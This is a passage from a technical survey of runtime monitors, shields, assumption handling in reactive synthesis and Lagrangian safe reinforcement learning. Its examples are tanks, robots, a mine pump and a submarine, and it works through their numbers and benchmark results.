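which means that at least one run of $\alpha$ from the previous state ends in the current one. Checking this directly would mean reasoning about differential equations while the system is running. ModelPlex does that work in advance and produces a formula of ordinary arithmetic, with a proof that any transition that satisfies the formula also satisfies the condition.

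Fulton and Platzer use the example of a car on a straight road whose controller chooses between a fixed acceleration $A$ and coasting. For a moving car with position $p$ and speed $v$, the check comes down to

$$(v^+ = v \,\wedge\, p^+ \geq p) \;\vee\; \Big(v^+ \geq v \,\wedge\, p^+ - p = \frac{(v^+)^2 - v^2}{2A}\Big).$$

The first half covers coasting and the second covers accelerating. If $A$ is 2 m/s² and the car was moving at 10 m/s, a new reading of 12 m/s fits the model only if the car has travelled 11 metres. A reading of 9 m/s fits neither half, so it raises an alarm, whether the cause is a headwind, a hill or a dragging brake.

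This formula is a model monitor, which checks what the environment did. ModelPlex also produces controller monitors, which check a decision before it reaches the motors. Mitsch and colleagues derived one for their ground robot. It requires the measured speed of the obstacle to be at most $V$, and it accepts three kinds of decision:

- braking at full power, at any distance;
- staying put, if the robot has already stopped;
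- any acceleration within the robot's limits, with steering that fits its speed, if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the distance in the safety formula.

With the earlier values, that distance is 3.03 metres for a robot moving at 2 m/s. If an unverified planner tries to accelerate with an obstacle 2.8 metres away, the monitor rejects the decision, much as a shield would. But the condition on the obstacle's speed applies to all three kinds of decision, so if the obstacle moves at 2.5 m/s, above the assumed maximum of 1.5 m/s, the monitor rejects every decision, including braking.

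### What the recoverability theorems require

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about fallback controllers, which take over after an alarm. Both theorems refer to an invariant $J$, a set of safe states that the modelled system never leaves. $J$ plays the same role as the winning region of a shield.

The first theorem covers bad control decisions. If the system is in $J$ and the controller monitor rejects a decision, the fallback controller can replace that decision before it has any physical effect. The system then stays in $J$ if the replacement passes the controller monitor and the resulting motion matches the model.

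A model violation is harder to repair, because the monitor detects it by comparing two measured states, after the motion between them has happened. The second theorem shows that the system would have stayed in $J$ if the fallback controller had acted at the start of the violating step and the motion had then followed the model. It does not guarantee that the system is actually in $J$ after the violation. At 98 litres, with another second of inflow to come, the tank is already outside its winning region.

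Early detection can still prevent an accident. The robot needs 3.5 metres to stop before an obstacle moving at 2.5 m/s reaches it, so it can brake in time if it measures that speed when the obstacle is 6 metres away. Showing this takes a separate calculation with the true speed, because the theorems assume that the motion follows the model once the fallback controller acts.

### Sensor errors and slow drift

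The car's formula contains exact equations, so with real sensors it would raise false alarms almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer's extended monitors check whether some true values within the sensors' known error could explain the readings. They also allow a bounded difference between the commanded and the actual input, for example when a wheel slips.

If the monitor compares only consecutive readings, it can miss a slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes to be constant, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. Two correct readings can therefore differ by up to 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Consecutive readings differ by only 0.1, so the monitor accepts them, but the first reading implies a speed of at most 0.6 and the fourth a speed of at least 0.7. A monitor that tracks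 which speeds are consistent with all the readings so far would detect the contradiction at the fourth reading.

Both kinds of monitor assume that the sensors stay within their stated error. The tank gauge that sticks at 3 litres breaks this assumption, but its readings remain consistent with the model.

### Why random behaviour needs a different test

If the model is probabilistic, a single transition rarely shows that the environment has left it. The delivery robot's model predicts one skid in 1,000 crossings, so a skid on the first day is consistent with the model. Only a transition with zero probability in the model justifies an immediate alarm. Otherwise, the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

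Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an operator tests each day's data separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each day. Even if the model is correct, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99 per cent. The operator could use a stricter threshold for each test, but it would have to become stricter as the number of tests grows, and a monitor may run for years.

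*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen value $\alpha$, however long the run. It also tests sets of models instead of single ones, because a model estimated from finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong and rejecting it would reveal little. It is more useful to test whether the true probabilities lie within given intervals, such as those that a robust shield learns from samples.

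### Betting against the model

The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Before each transition, the gambler announces a payoff $e(x)$ for every possible next state $x$, and the wealth is then multiplied by the payoff for the state that occurs. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution that the model allows:

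$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \leq 1 \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in the model's set}.$$

If the model is correct, no strategy of fair bets can increase the expected wealth. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. This limits false alarms. If the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 20, the expected wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of having reached 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however long the run lasts, and the general result is called Ville's inequality.

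Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. The designers have overlooked a wind, which raises the true probability to 0.95. Consider a bet that pays 1.1 if the move succeeds and 0.4 if the agent slips. The highest expected payoff that the model allows is

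$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995,$$

so the bet is fair. What matters for the growth of a product is the average logarithm of the payoff. With the wind, it is

$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045.$$

The wealth therefore reaches 20 after about $\ln 20 / 0.045 \approx 67$ moves to the right. Without the wind, the average logarithm is negative even at a success probability of 0.85, so the wealth shrinks.

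A bolder bet can be worse for monitoring. A bet that pays $1/0.85 \approx 1.18$ for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff with the wind is about 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. But the first slip would take all the gambler's wealth, and after that the monitor could never raise an alarm.

A gambler who knew about the wind could reduce the 67 moves only to about 59, using the best fair bet, which multiplies the stake by about 1.12 after a success and 0.33 after a slip. Stricter control of false alarms adds relatively little time: with $\alpha = 0.001$, the original bet needs about 154 moves. Small departures take far longer to detect. If the true success probability were 0.87, just outside the model's interval, even the best bet would need more than 1,800 moves.

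A change late in a run can also be hard to detect, because a gambler who keeps betting against a correct model loses almost everything. After 1,000 moves with a success probability of 0.75, the original bet would need about 3,600 windy moves to reach 20. Better strategies avoid these losses by choosing a payoff of 1 for every outcome while the data fit the model. Kurečka and colleagues also note that the same bets can be used to build detectors for changes at an unknown time.

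### Choosing what the monitor looks at

The gambler does not know about the wind and has to learn which bets pay. How fast it learns depends on the features, which are the information its bets can use. Kurečka and colleagues compare several designs on a line of 13 cells where the agent chooses "left" 90 per cent of the time.

| Information used for the bets | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
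| The true probabilities, as a reference | about 130 |
| Positions of the current and next cell | about 350 |
| How well each outcome agreed with the prediction | about 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every transition | about 2,100 |

The last design has to learn about the wind separately in every cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The design in the third row pools all the data but ignores direction. With the wind, moves to the right succeed 95 per cent of the time and moves to the left 55 per cent. If the agent goes left and right equally often, the average is 75 per cent, exactly the centre of the model's intervals, so this monitor cannot detect the wind however long it runs.

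Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that divides its initial wealth among 300 betting strategies with randomly drawn parameters. The wealth of successful strategies grows and soon dominates the total, so the monitor does not have to pick a strategy in advance. They tested it on 925 instances from 23 environments (18 standard benchmark models and five windy grid worlds). Each instance had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In the 148 instances where the model was correct or its intervals covered the true probabilities, fewer than 5 per cent of the runs raised a false alarm, as the theory requires.

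The rates of missed departures cover only runs in which a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0 per cent of these runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for bets based on agreement with the prediction and 21.5 per cent for separate estimates. By subtraction, the reference monitor raised no alarm in about 22,900 runs with a wrong model, roughly a tenth of the total. Because the rates exclude these runs, the real share of missed departures is higher for every design.

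In the grid worlds, a version that used the agent's coordinates detected nearly twice as many departures as the version without them. But coordinates suit this fault particularly well because the wind always blows in the same direction. Designers who don't know what will go wrong can't tailor their features to it this way. The experiments also included no transitions that are impossible under the model, which are the easiest to detect because one occurrence is enough.

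### Estimating the danger instead of testing the model

Departures from the model are sometimes harmless, and a system can be in danger while behaving exactly as modelled. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that estimate the probability of a violation within a fixed number of future steps. In one example, an aircraft approaches a runway while vehicles are crossing it, and its cameras report the vehicles' positions imprecisely.

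The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, in which the true state produces uncertain observations. The model's transition probabilities are intervals learned from simulated runs. For each sequence of observations, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, this estimate is never lower than the risk calculated from those probabilities.

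In a task with two robots, a monitor based on point estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the tested sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was greatest in a test with situations that were rare in the training data. Intervals stay wide where there are few samples, so the interval monitor reports a high risk, whereas point estimates sometimes made very dangerous situations look safe.

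The interval monitor was less reliable when the researchers withheld some state variables from the learner. In a simplified version of snakes and ladders, it then underestimated the risk for some sequences. On the largest aircraft tasks, none of the methods came close to the ideal monitor, which Skurka and colleagues attribute partly to the rarity of violations in the data. This kind of monitor can warn before any harm occurs, but it relies on its own model being correct, so it can't replace a test of that model.

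### Combining monitors for several assumptions

A proof usually rests on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. If three monitors output confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, an operator still has to judge whether the guarantee applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to combine these confidences. The designers first verify the system under stated assumptions and write a logical formula for the combination of them that is sufficient for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that the assumption holds in about 90 per cent of the cases in which its monitor outputs 0.9. Finally, they combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

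If safety requires all the assumptions at once, the natural way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them. Three monitors that each report 0.9 then give a combined confidence of about 0.73. This is exact only if the assumptions hold or fail independently; otherwise the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues also consider a weighted average, which can be dangerously optimistic. If two monitors report 1 and the third reports 0.1, the product is 0.1, but the plain average is 0.7 even though one necessary assumption is probably false.

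Ruchkin and colleagues bound the average calibration error of both functions. For the product only, they also bound what they call the conservative calibration error, which counts overconfidence but not excessive caution. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

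The combined confidence is a good estimate of the probability of safety only if broken assumptions usually lead to failures. Excess inflow into a half-full tank breaks an assumption but causes no harm, so a monitor that reacts to it would often warn unnecessarily. Calibration also depends on how often different situations occur. If the environment has changed since the monitor was calibrated, a reported confidence of 0.9 may no longer correspond to a 90 per cent probability of safety, and these are the changes the monitor is supposed to detect.

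### Harm before the alarm

Suppose the delivery robot's model allows a skid probability of at most 1 in 1,000 crossings, but new tyres have raised the true probability to 1 in 100. Because the model also allows a skid probability of zero, a fair bet can't increase the gambler's wealth after a safe crossing. The monitor therefore can't raise an alarm before the first skid, which puts the robot in the river. The best bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 10 after a skid and by 0.991 after a safe crossing, so even one skid is not enough to reach the 20 needed for an alarm.

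Choosing better features to model can help. For example, a robot's wheels may slip slightly many times before it skids off a bridge. If the model also predicts how often the wheels slip, the monitor can detect the change from these harmless events. A fleet of robots can also pool its data, so that data from the first accidents helps protect the remaining robots. Neither approach helps if the first departure from the model is itself the accident, such as the collapse of the bridge.

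Some failures never violate the model. If nobody wrote a temperature rule, a tank can stay at 40 °C while matching its model of water levels perfectly. A monitor also receives data only from states the system visits, so a fault in an emergency valve can remain undetected until the emergency. Fulton and Platzer address part of this problem with a version of their algorithm that prioritizes actions likely to rule out one of its candidate models. This helps the system eliminate wrong candidates sooner, but it does not direct the search towards faults that no candidate includes.

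## What a shield does after an assumption has failed

After a monitor raises an alarm, the shield still has to allow or block the agent's next action. The correctness theorem doesn't determine which, because it covers only runs in which the environment follows the model. Designers can therefore choose any response to a violation without weakening the original guarantee.

### Why the original shield then allows everything

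In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the response follows from the definition of the safe game states. Let $Q$ be the states of the specification automaton and $F$ all of these except the error state. Let $Q_M$ be the states of the abstraction automaton and $F_M$ its accepting states. The safe states of the game are

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

The second part contains the states in which the readings have contradicted the abstraction. Once the game enters this part, it never leaves, so the shield then allows every action.

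The second part is necessary because the environment may pick any label in each round. With the tank at 50 litres, it could pick a level of 100, and no action could prevent that. If this move counted against the system, the environment could win from every state and no shield would exist. The limits on the flows affect the game only because the system wins if the environment breaks them. Alshiekh and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the system only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

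This explains how the algorithm should treat contradictions when it computes the winning region, but a deployed shield could respond differently. Suppose the reading jumps from 52 to 55 litres in one second with the valve open. The shield still has a record of the valve's setting and how long that setting must last, along with the new reading. It could restart the abstraction at 55 litres and look up the allowed actions as before. If the inflow then stays within its limits, all the tank's rules hold from that point on. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes similar additions to a finished controller, known as recovery transitions.

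Restarting fails if the new state is outside the winning region. At 98 litres, when the valve must stay open for one more second, no action is certain to satisfy every rule. Keeping the valve open would satisfy them all if the level rose by no more than 1 litre. When a system can't enforce its guarantees, the method in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) chooses a strategy that satisfies them for at least some behaviour of the environment, if such a strategy exists.

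### Specifications that hold because an assumption fails

The same problem affects any specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a broken assumption satisfies the specification vacuously. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a controller that only has to satisfy the implication may stop serving planes altogether.

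A controller can also cause the violation itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets injured, and then injures one. Their formal example is

$$\big(\mathbf{GF}\,r \wedge \mathbf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg r\,\mathbf{W}\,g))\big) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathbf{X}g).$$

The assumptions are that requests $r$ keep coming forever and that there is a grant $g$ between any two requests. ($\mathbf{W}$ is a weaker "until" that allows the grant never to come.) The guarantee is that a grant follows every request one step later. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after the first request the environment can only repeat the request or stop making requests, and either breaks an assumption.

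An agent can't make a sound abstraction fail, because the abstraction accepts everything the real environment does under any choice of actions. But an assumption can fail if it was true only because of how people used to run the system. In one version of the tank, the level always rises by 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. Suppose the level never exceeded 95 litres in a year of manual operation, and the designers add this limit to the abstraction. The shield then lets the agent open the valve at 95 litres, because every level that could follow contradicts the abstraction and counts as a win. Without the extra assumption, the shield would have kept the valve closed.

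One remedy is to give the implication a stricter meaning, which Bloem and colleagues trace to Klein and Pnueli, among others. The system must then keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A missing grant counts as a failure because it happens before the environment has broken an assumption. But if the grant only has to come eventually, withholding it violates no safety guarantee, and the trick works again. The stricter meaning doesn't help the tank either, since the level passes 95 litres before it reaches 100.

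*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells, where the upper and lower rows connect only through the middle column. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. An existing synthesis tool produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up and then occupies the lower left corner forever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own two corners.

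Majumdar and colleagues therefore also require that, at every point in a run, the environment can still meet its recurring obligations. The robot then waits for the obstacle to clear the way before making its visits. Designers can't add this requirement as another rule in the specification, because it concerns what could still happen, not only what happens in a single trace. The method works for GR(1), a part of LTL that combines safety rules with requirements that something keeps happening. Even with the extra requirement, computing time still grows at most quadratically with the number of states.

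Designers can also check a specification before they use it. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* calls a specification non-well-separated if the system can force the environment to violate the assumptions made about it, and shows how to find a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. The problem was common among 79 specifications. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, instead computes controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even where they could.

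A check of this kind would expose the problem with the 95-litre limit, because an open valve forces the level past it. The check would miss it in the original tank, where the outflow can equal the inflow, so the modelled environment could hold the level at 95 litres with the valve open. The shield would still let the valve open at 95 litres, and a real tank with little outflow would overflow.

### Preparing for a known kind of violation

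If designers know how an assumption is likely to fail, they can prepare a response. Suppose the tank's inflow may sometimes reach 3 litres a second instead of 2. The table compares the original shield with four ways to prepare for this.

| Preparation | Highest level at which the valve may open | What holds when the inflow reaches 3 litres a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 litres | No guarantee |
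| Assume 3 litres at all times | 90 litres | All four rules |
| Tolerate one such second in any three | 92 litres | All four rules, if the excess is no more frequent |
| Fallback that may close the valve early | 92 litres | No overflow, but the three-second rule may be broken |
| Switch to the 90-litre shield after an excess | 93 litres | All four rules after the switch, if the tank is then in the new winning region |

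The limits follow from the worst case over three seconds. If every second can bring 3 litres, the level can rise by 9. If only one second can, it rises by at most $3 + 2 + 2 = 7$. The same sum gives the limit for the fallback, because the excess may come in the third second, too late to close the valve before the water arrives. (The three shields with limits of 90 or 92 also have to close a valve that is free to move at 97 litres, where the original could leave it open.)

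The third row is an example of what Ehlers and Topcu (2014) aim for in *Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis*. As Bloem and colleagues describe the method, the guarantees survive up to $k$ violations of safety assumptions between violation-free periods, if those periods are long enough for the system to recover. Tolerating violations of one assumption can make it impossible to tolerate violations of another, in which case the method shows the designer the best available combinations. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann compute strategies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible and need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies.

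A weaker form of robustness, used in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012), ensures that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. This rules out a controller that keeps violating its guarantees forever after one assumption fails. That is useful if each violation means a delayed response, but it offers little protection if each one means a flood from a tank in someone's attic.

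The fallback controller in the fourth row itself assumes that the inflow never exceeds 3 litres a second, the reading arrives on time and a closed valve lets nothing in. If the valve sticks open, the fallback fails along with the shield, but a second valve further up the pipe might still work. Closing the valve also protects the tank only for a while. An outflow of 1 litre a second would empty it from 95 litres in about a minute and a half, so someone has to take over before then.

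This fallback helps because it is allowed to do something the agent is not. If it had to follow the three-second rule and had no other valve, it would have no options beyond the agent's, and the shield would have to stop the valve from opening above 90 litres, as in the second row.

Switching to a reserve model has a similar limitation. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the inflow is 3 litres a second from the start, the level is 96 litres after one second, with two seconds left. The stricter shield requires a level of 93 litres or below at that point, so the switch comes too late. If the valve opens at 50 litres, the switch works and protects every later opening.

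### Obeying several models at once

Fulton and Platzer's model update learning avoids a late switch by allowing, from the start, only actions that are safe under all the candidate models. In their cruise-control test, an unknown factor $p$ multiplies the car's acceleration relative to the car in front. Suppose the car is closing in at 10 m/s, its brakes should deliver 4 m/s², and the candidates are $p = 1$ and $p = 0.5$. Matching the other car's speed takes 12.5 metres under the first model and 25 under the second, so the car must start braking at least 25 metres away. Half a second of braking lowers the closing speed by 2 m/s under the first model and 1 m/s under the second. If the speed falls by 2 m/s, the algorithm discards the second model and lets the car come closer before it brakes.

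The safety theorem assumes that the set contains an accurate model, and a second theorem shows that the algorithm never discards this model. Designers produce candidate models using transformations that change a model, its controller and its safety proof together. One transformation turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and changes the controller so that it keeps clear of the whole circle. Fulton and Platzer recommend applying these transformations mainly before deployment, because updating models and proofs takes a lot of computation.

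In 1,000 simulated training episodes, each with a randomly chosen error that stayed constant within the episode, the method had no safety violations. An earlier method by Fulton and Platzer, which did not maintain a set of models, had 204 crashes and earned less reward. The experiments were designed for cases in which the set contains the true model, so the theorem predicts no crashes.

If the true model is missing from the candidates, the algorithm can end up in the same position as the original shield. Suppose $p$ is really 0.3. Half a second of braking lowers the closing speed by only 0.6 m/s, which contradicts both candidates, so the algorithm discards them. The published algorithm allows every action that is safe under all remaining models. With no models left, every action vacuously meets this condition, including accelerating, even though the car still needs about 37 metres to match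 the other car's speed. An implementation should therefore hand over to a fallback controller if no models remain.

The algorithm also can't normally bring back a discarded model, which is a problem if the environment changes later. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the end of each stage, provided the next stage can safely start from there. Regular resets might also help with slow changes such as wear, but the agent would have to be more cautious after each one.

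### Repairing the specification

Reserve models cover only failures that somebody has foreseen. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the specification after a violation instead. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. It has two rules:

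$$\mathbf{G}(\text{high water} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}) \qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{methane} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{pump})$$

These rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the designers assume this never happens. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, by Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, presents algorithms that suggest assumptions to add to an unrealisable specification to make it realisable. But an assumption that removes a conflict from the specification may be false in the mine.

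When high water and methane do occur together, the method of Georgescu and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. A checker detects that the observations contradict an assumption, and the system pauses the agent's normal operation.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples proposes weaker assumptions that permit what has just happened. Here it can simply drop the assumption that the two hazards never coincide.
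3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it can't, the tool produces a counterstrategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees, repeatedly if necessary, until the system can keep them.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield.

For the mine, the first rule becomes $\mathbf{G}((\text{high water} \wedge \neg\text{methane}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{pump})$. The logic alone doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rule about water because they consider pumping in methane highly dangerous.

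The proofs show that the new assumptions permit the observed run and everything the old ones permitted, and that the system can keep the new guarantees. They do not show that these guarantees are enough for safety. The method tries smaller changes first, but if all of them fail, it can end with a guarantee that requires nothing.

The second task is a modified version of Seaquest, where the submarine again has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The model assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it starts using two once 48 units remain. The method changes the assumption to "one or two units" and drops the requirement to reach divers at depths that are now too far away. A rate of three units per step would require another repair.

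Georgescu and colleagues trained agents where the assumptions held and tested them where the assumptions failed, with ten random seeds for the mine and five for the submarine.

| Task | Shield | Successful test episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | None | 0% | −672 |
| Mine | Fixed, both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Mine | Adaptive | 100% | −765 |
| Submarine | Fixed | 0% | 0 |
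| Submarine | Repaired in advance | 100% | 75.6 |
| Submarine | Adaptive | 100% | 58.8 |

When the mine's two rules conflict, the fixed shield in the second row allows any action, and no test episode succeeded. By comparison, the adaptive shield reduces reward only slightly. However, an episode in the mine counts as successful if the agent follows the repaired rules, which allow the water to stay high for as long as there is methane.

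The submarine's result also depends on when the violation occurred. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps and, at the new rate, 46 units of oxygen. The change came with 48 units left, which is just enough to surface even from the bottom. If it had come with 40 units left, no repaired shield could have saved a submarine at the bottom, although the original shield would have allowed it to be there.

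Pausing is the only protection while the method computes a repair. A simulator can pause the environment too, but in a real mine the water would keep rising. In the experiment, the water counts as high at 10 units, can rise to at most 18 and gains up to 2 units per step. With the pump off, it could rise from that level to the maximum in four steps. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair loop can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A real system would need a fallback controller during repairs, but in this mine neither pump setting is safe when both hazards are present.

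Another option is to give the system new abilities instead of weaker rules. The method in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) also detects violations and relaxes the assumptions while a robot is working, but it then suggests new skills that would let the robot complete its task. For the mine, the new skill might be clearing the methane with a fan so that the pump can run, but someone would first have to install the fan.

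## What training with safety penalties assures

Shields and fallback controllers intervene while a system is running. A policy trained with safety penalties learns to avoid unsafe behaviour, but nothing blocks its actions after training. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods, which adjust the size of this penalty automatically, dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning.

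### A fixed penalty

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$ and $c_t$ the cost, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later steps count for less. The expected return and expected cost of a policy $\pi$ are then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

With a fixed penalty $w$ per unit of cost, the agent maximises $J(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$.

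Training with safety penalties discourages violations but does not forbid them. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of 10 but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a violation, which carries a penalty of 500. The expected net gain is $10 - 0.01 \times 500 = 5$, so a perfectly trained agent takes the shortcut every time. Over 1,000 trips, it causes about ten violations and still gains about 5,000 in reward after penalties.

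A penalty above 1,000 would deter the agent from this shortcut. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000, and no finite penalty deters an agent from every risk. Very high penalties also stop useful work. If the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 per delivery and the penalty for a skid exceeds 1,000, it does best to stay at the depot. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that tuning such penalty weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", because the weight has no simple relation to the behaviour it produces.

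Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that delivers packages between buildings in wind. The agent lost reward for each collision and a little for each step. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. A larger collision penalty might have led it around the buildings, but someone would have had to find the right size by trial and error.

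### A limit on expected cost

Designers can instead set a limit $d$ on the expected cost and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d.$$

Lagrangian methods turn this into the search for a policy and a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$ that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\,\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

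For any fixed $\lambda$ this is the same as a fixed penalty, since $\lambda d$ is a constant. The difference is that the algorithm updates $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the cost measured in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a learned price of constraint violation", rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

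Suppose each episode consists of 100 trips on which the agent can take the shortcut, and the limit is 0.5 violations per episode. Assume there is no discounting and each violation counts as 1 before the multiplier is applied. Taking the shortcut every time causes one violation per episode on average, so the best policy within the limit takes it on half the trips. About 39 per cent of episodes will then contain at least one violation, which the designers' limit allows.

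The example also shows why the multiplier can oscillate. The shortcut is worth $10 - 0.01\lambda$, so a perfect optimiser always takes it when $\lambda$ is below 1,000 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above. The update pushes $\lambda$ back and forth across 1,000, and the expected number of violations alternates between one and zero. The agent meets the limit on average over training, but about half of the policies exceed it. Neural networks change more gradually but can also oscillate.

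### What the convergence theorem covers

Constrained reinforcement learning is not a convex problem, so it is not obvious that any value of $\lambda$ leads to the best policy within the limit. Paternain and colleagues prove that the minimum over $\lambda$ in the formula above equals the highest return that any policy can achieve within the limit. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

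The proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, some policy produces that mixture. The problem is therefore a linear programme in the shares, so replacing the constraint with a penalty of the right weight leaves the optimal value unchanged.

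Paternain and colleagues show that the result holds approximately for neural networks. If the network's action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the intended ones in every state, the shares are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. They also show that algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and updating the multiplier converge under further assumptions.

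Even if all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to the expected cost of the optimal policy in the environment where the agent trained. It does not limit cost in a single episode, before convergence, or in a different environment. Discounting weakens the result further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation at step 500 counts less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start.

### What meeting the limit means on a benchmark

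Researchers usually test these methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, often with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The agent typically incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends in a forbidden zone or moving too fast. An agent can therefore meet the limit while breaking the rules for an average of 25 steps per episode.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on eight of these tasks, at two cost limits each: the update above, a refined version of it, and a fixed multiplier chosen from earlier experiments. In 18 of the 48 combinations of method, task and limit, the cost averaged over ten training runs and the last 5 per cent of training exceeded the limit, although often only slightly. All three methods exceeded the limit of 25 on one navigation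 task.

Results also varied between training runs. In a task where a robot has to press buttons, the refined update had an average cost of 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.39 between runs. The average is within the limit of 25, but if the results were roughly symmetric, nearly half of the trained policies exceeded that limit.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design", and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. On the navigation task just mentioned, however, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return under the basic update from 22.8 to 6.6.

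A policy with an acceptable average can still have many bad episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average and how often episodes were bad for the final policies of a simulated swimming robot, with a limit of 25. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms, and PID and ADRC are two ways of updating the multiplier.

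| Method | Average cost | Episodes above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28.0% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.8 | 14.2% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 37.9% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.0 | 12.2% |

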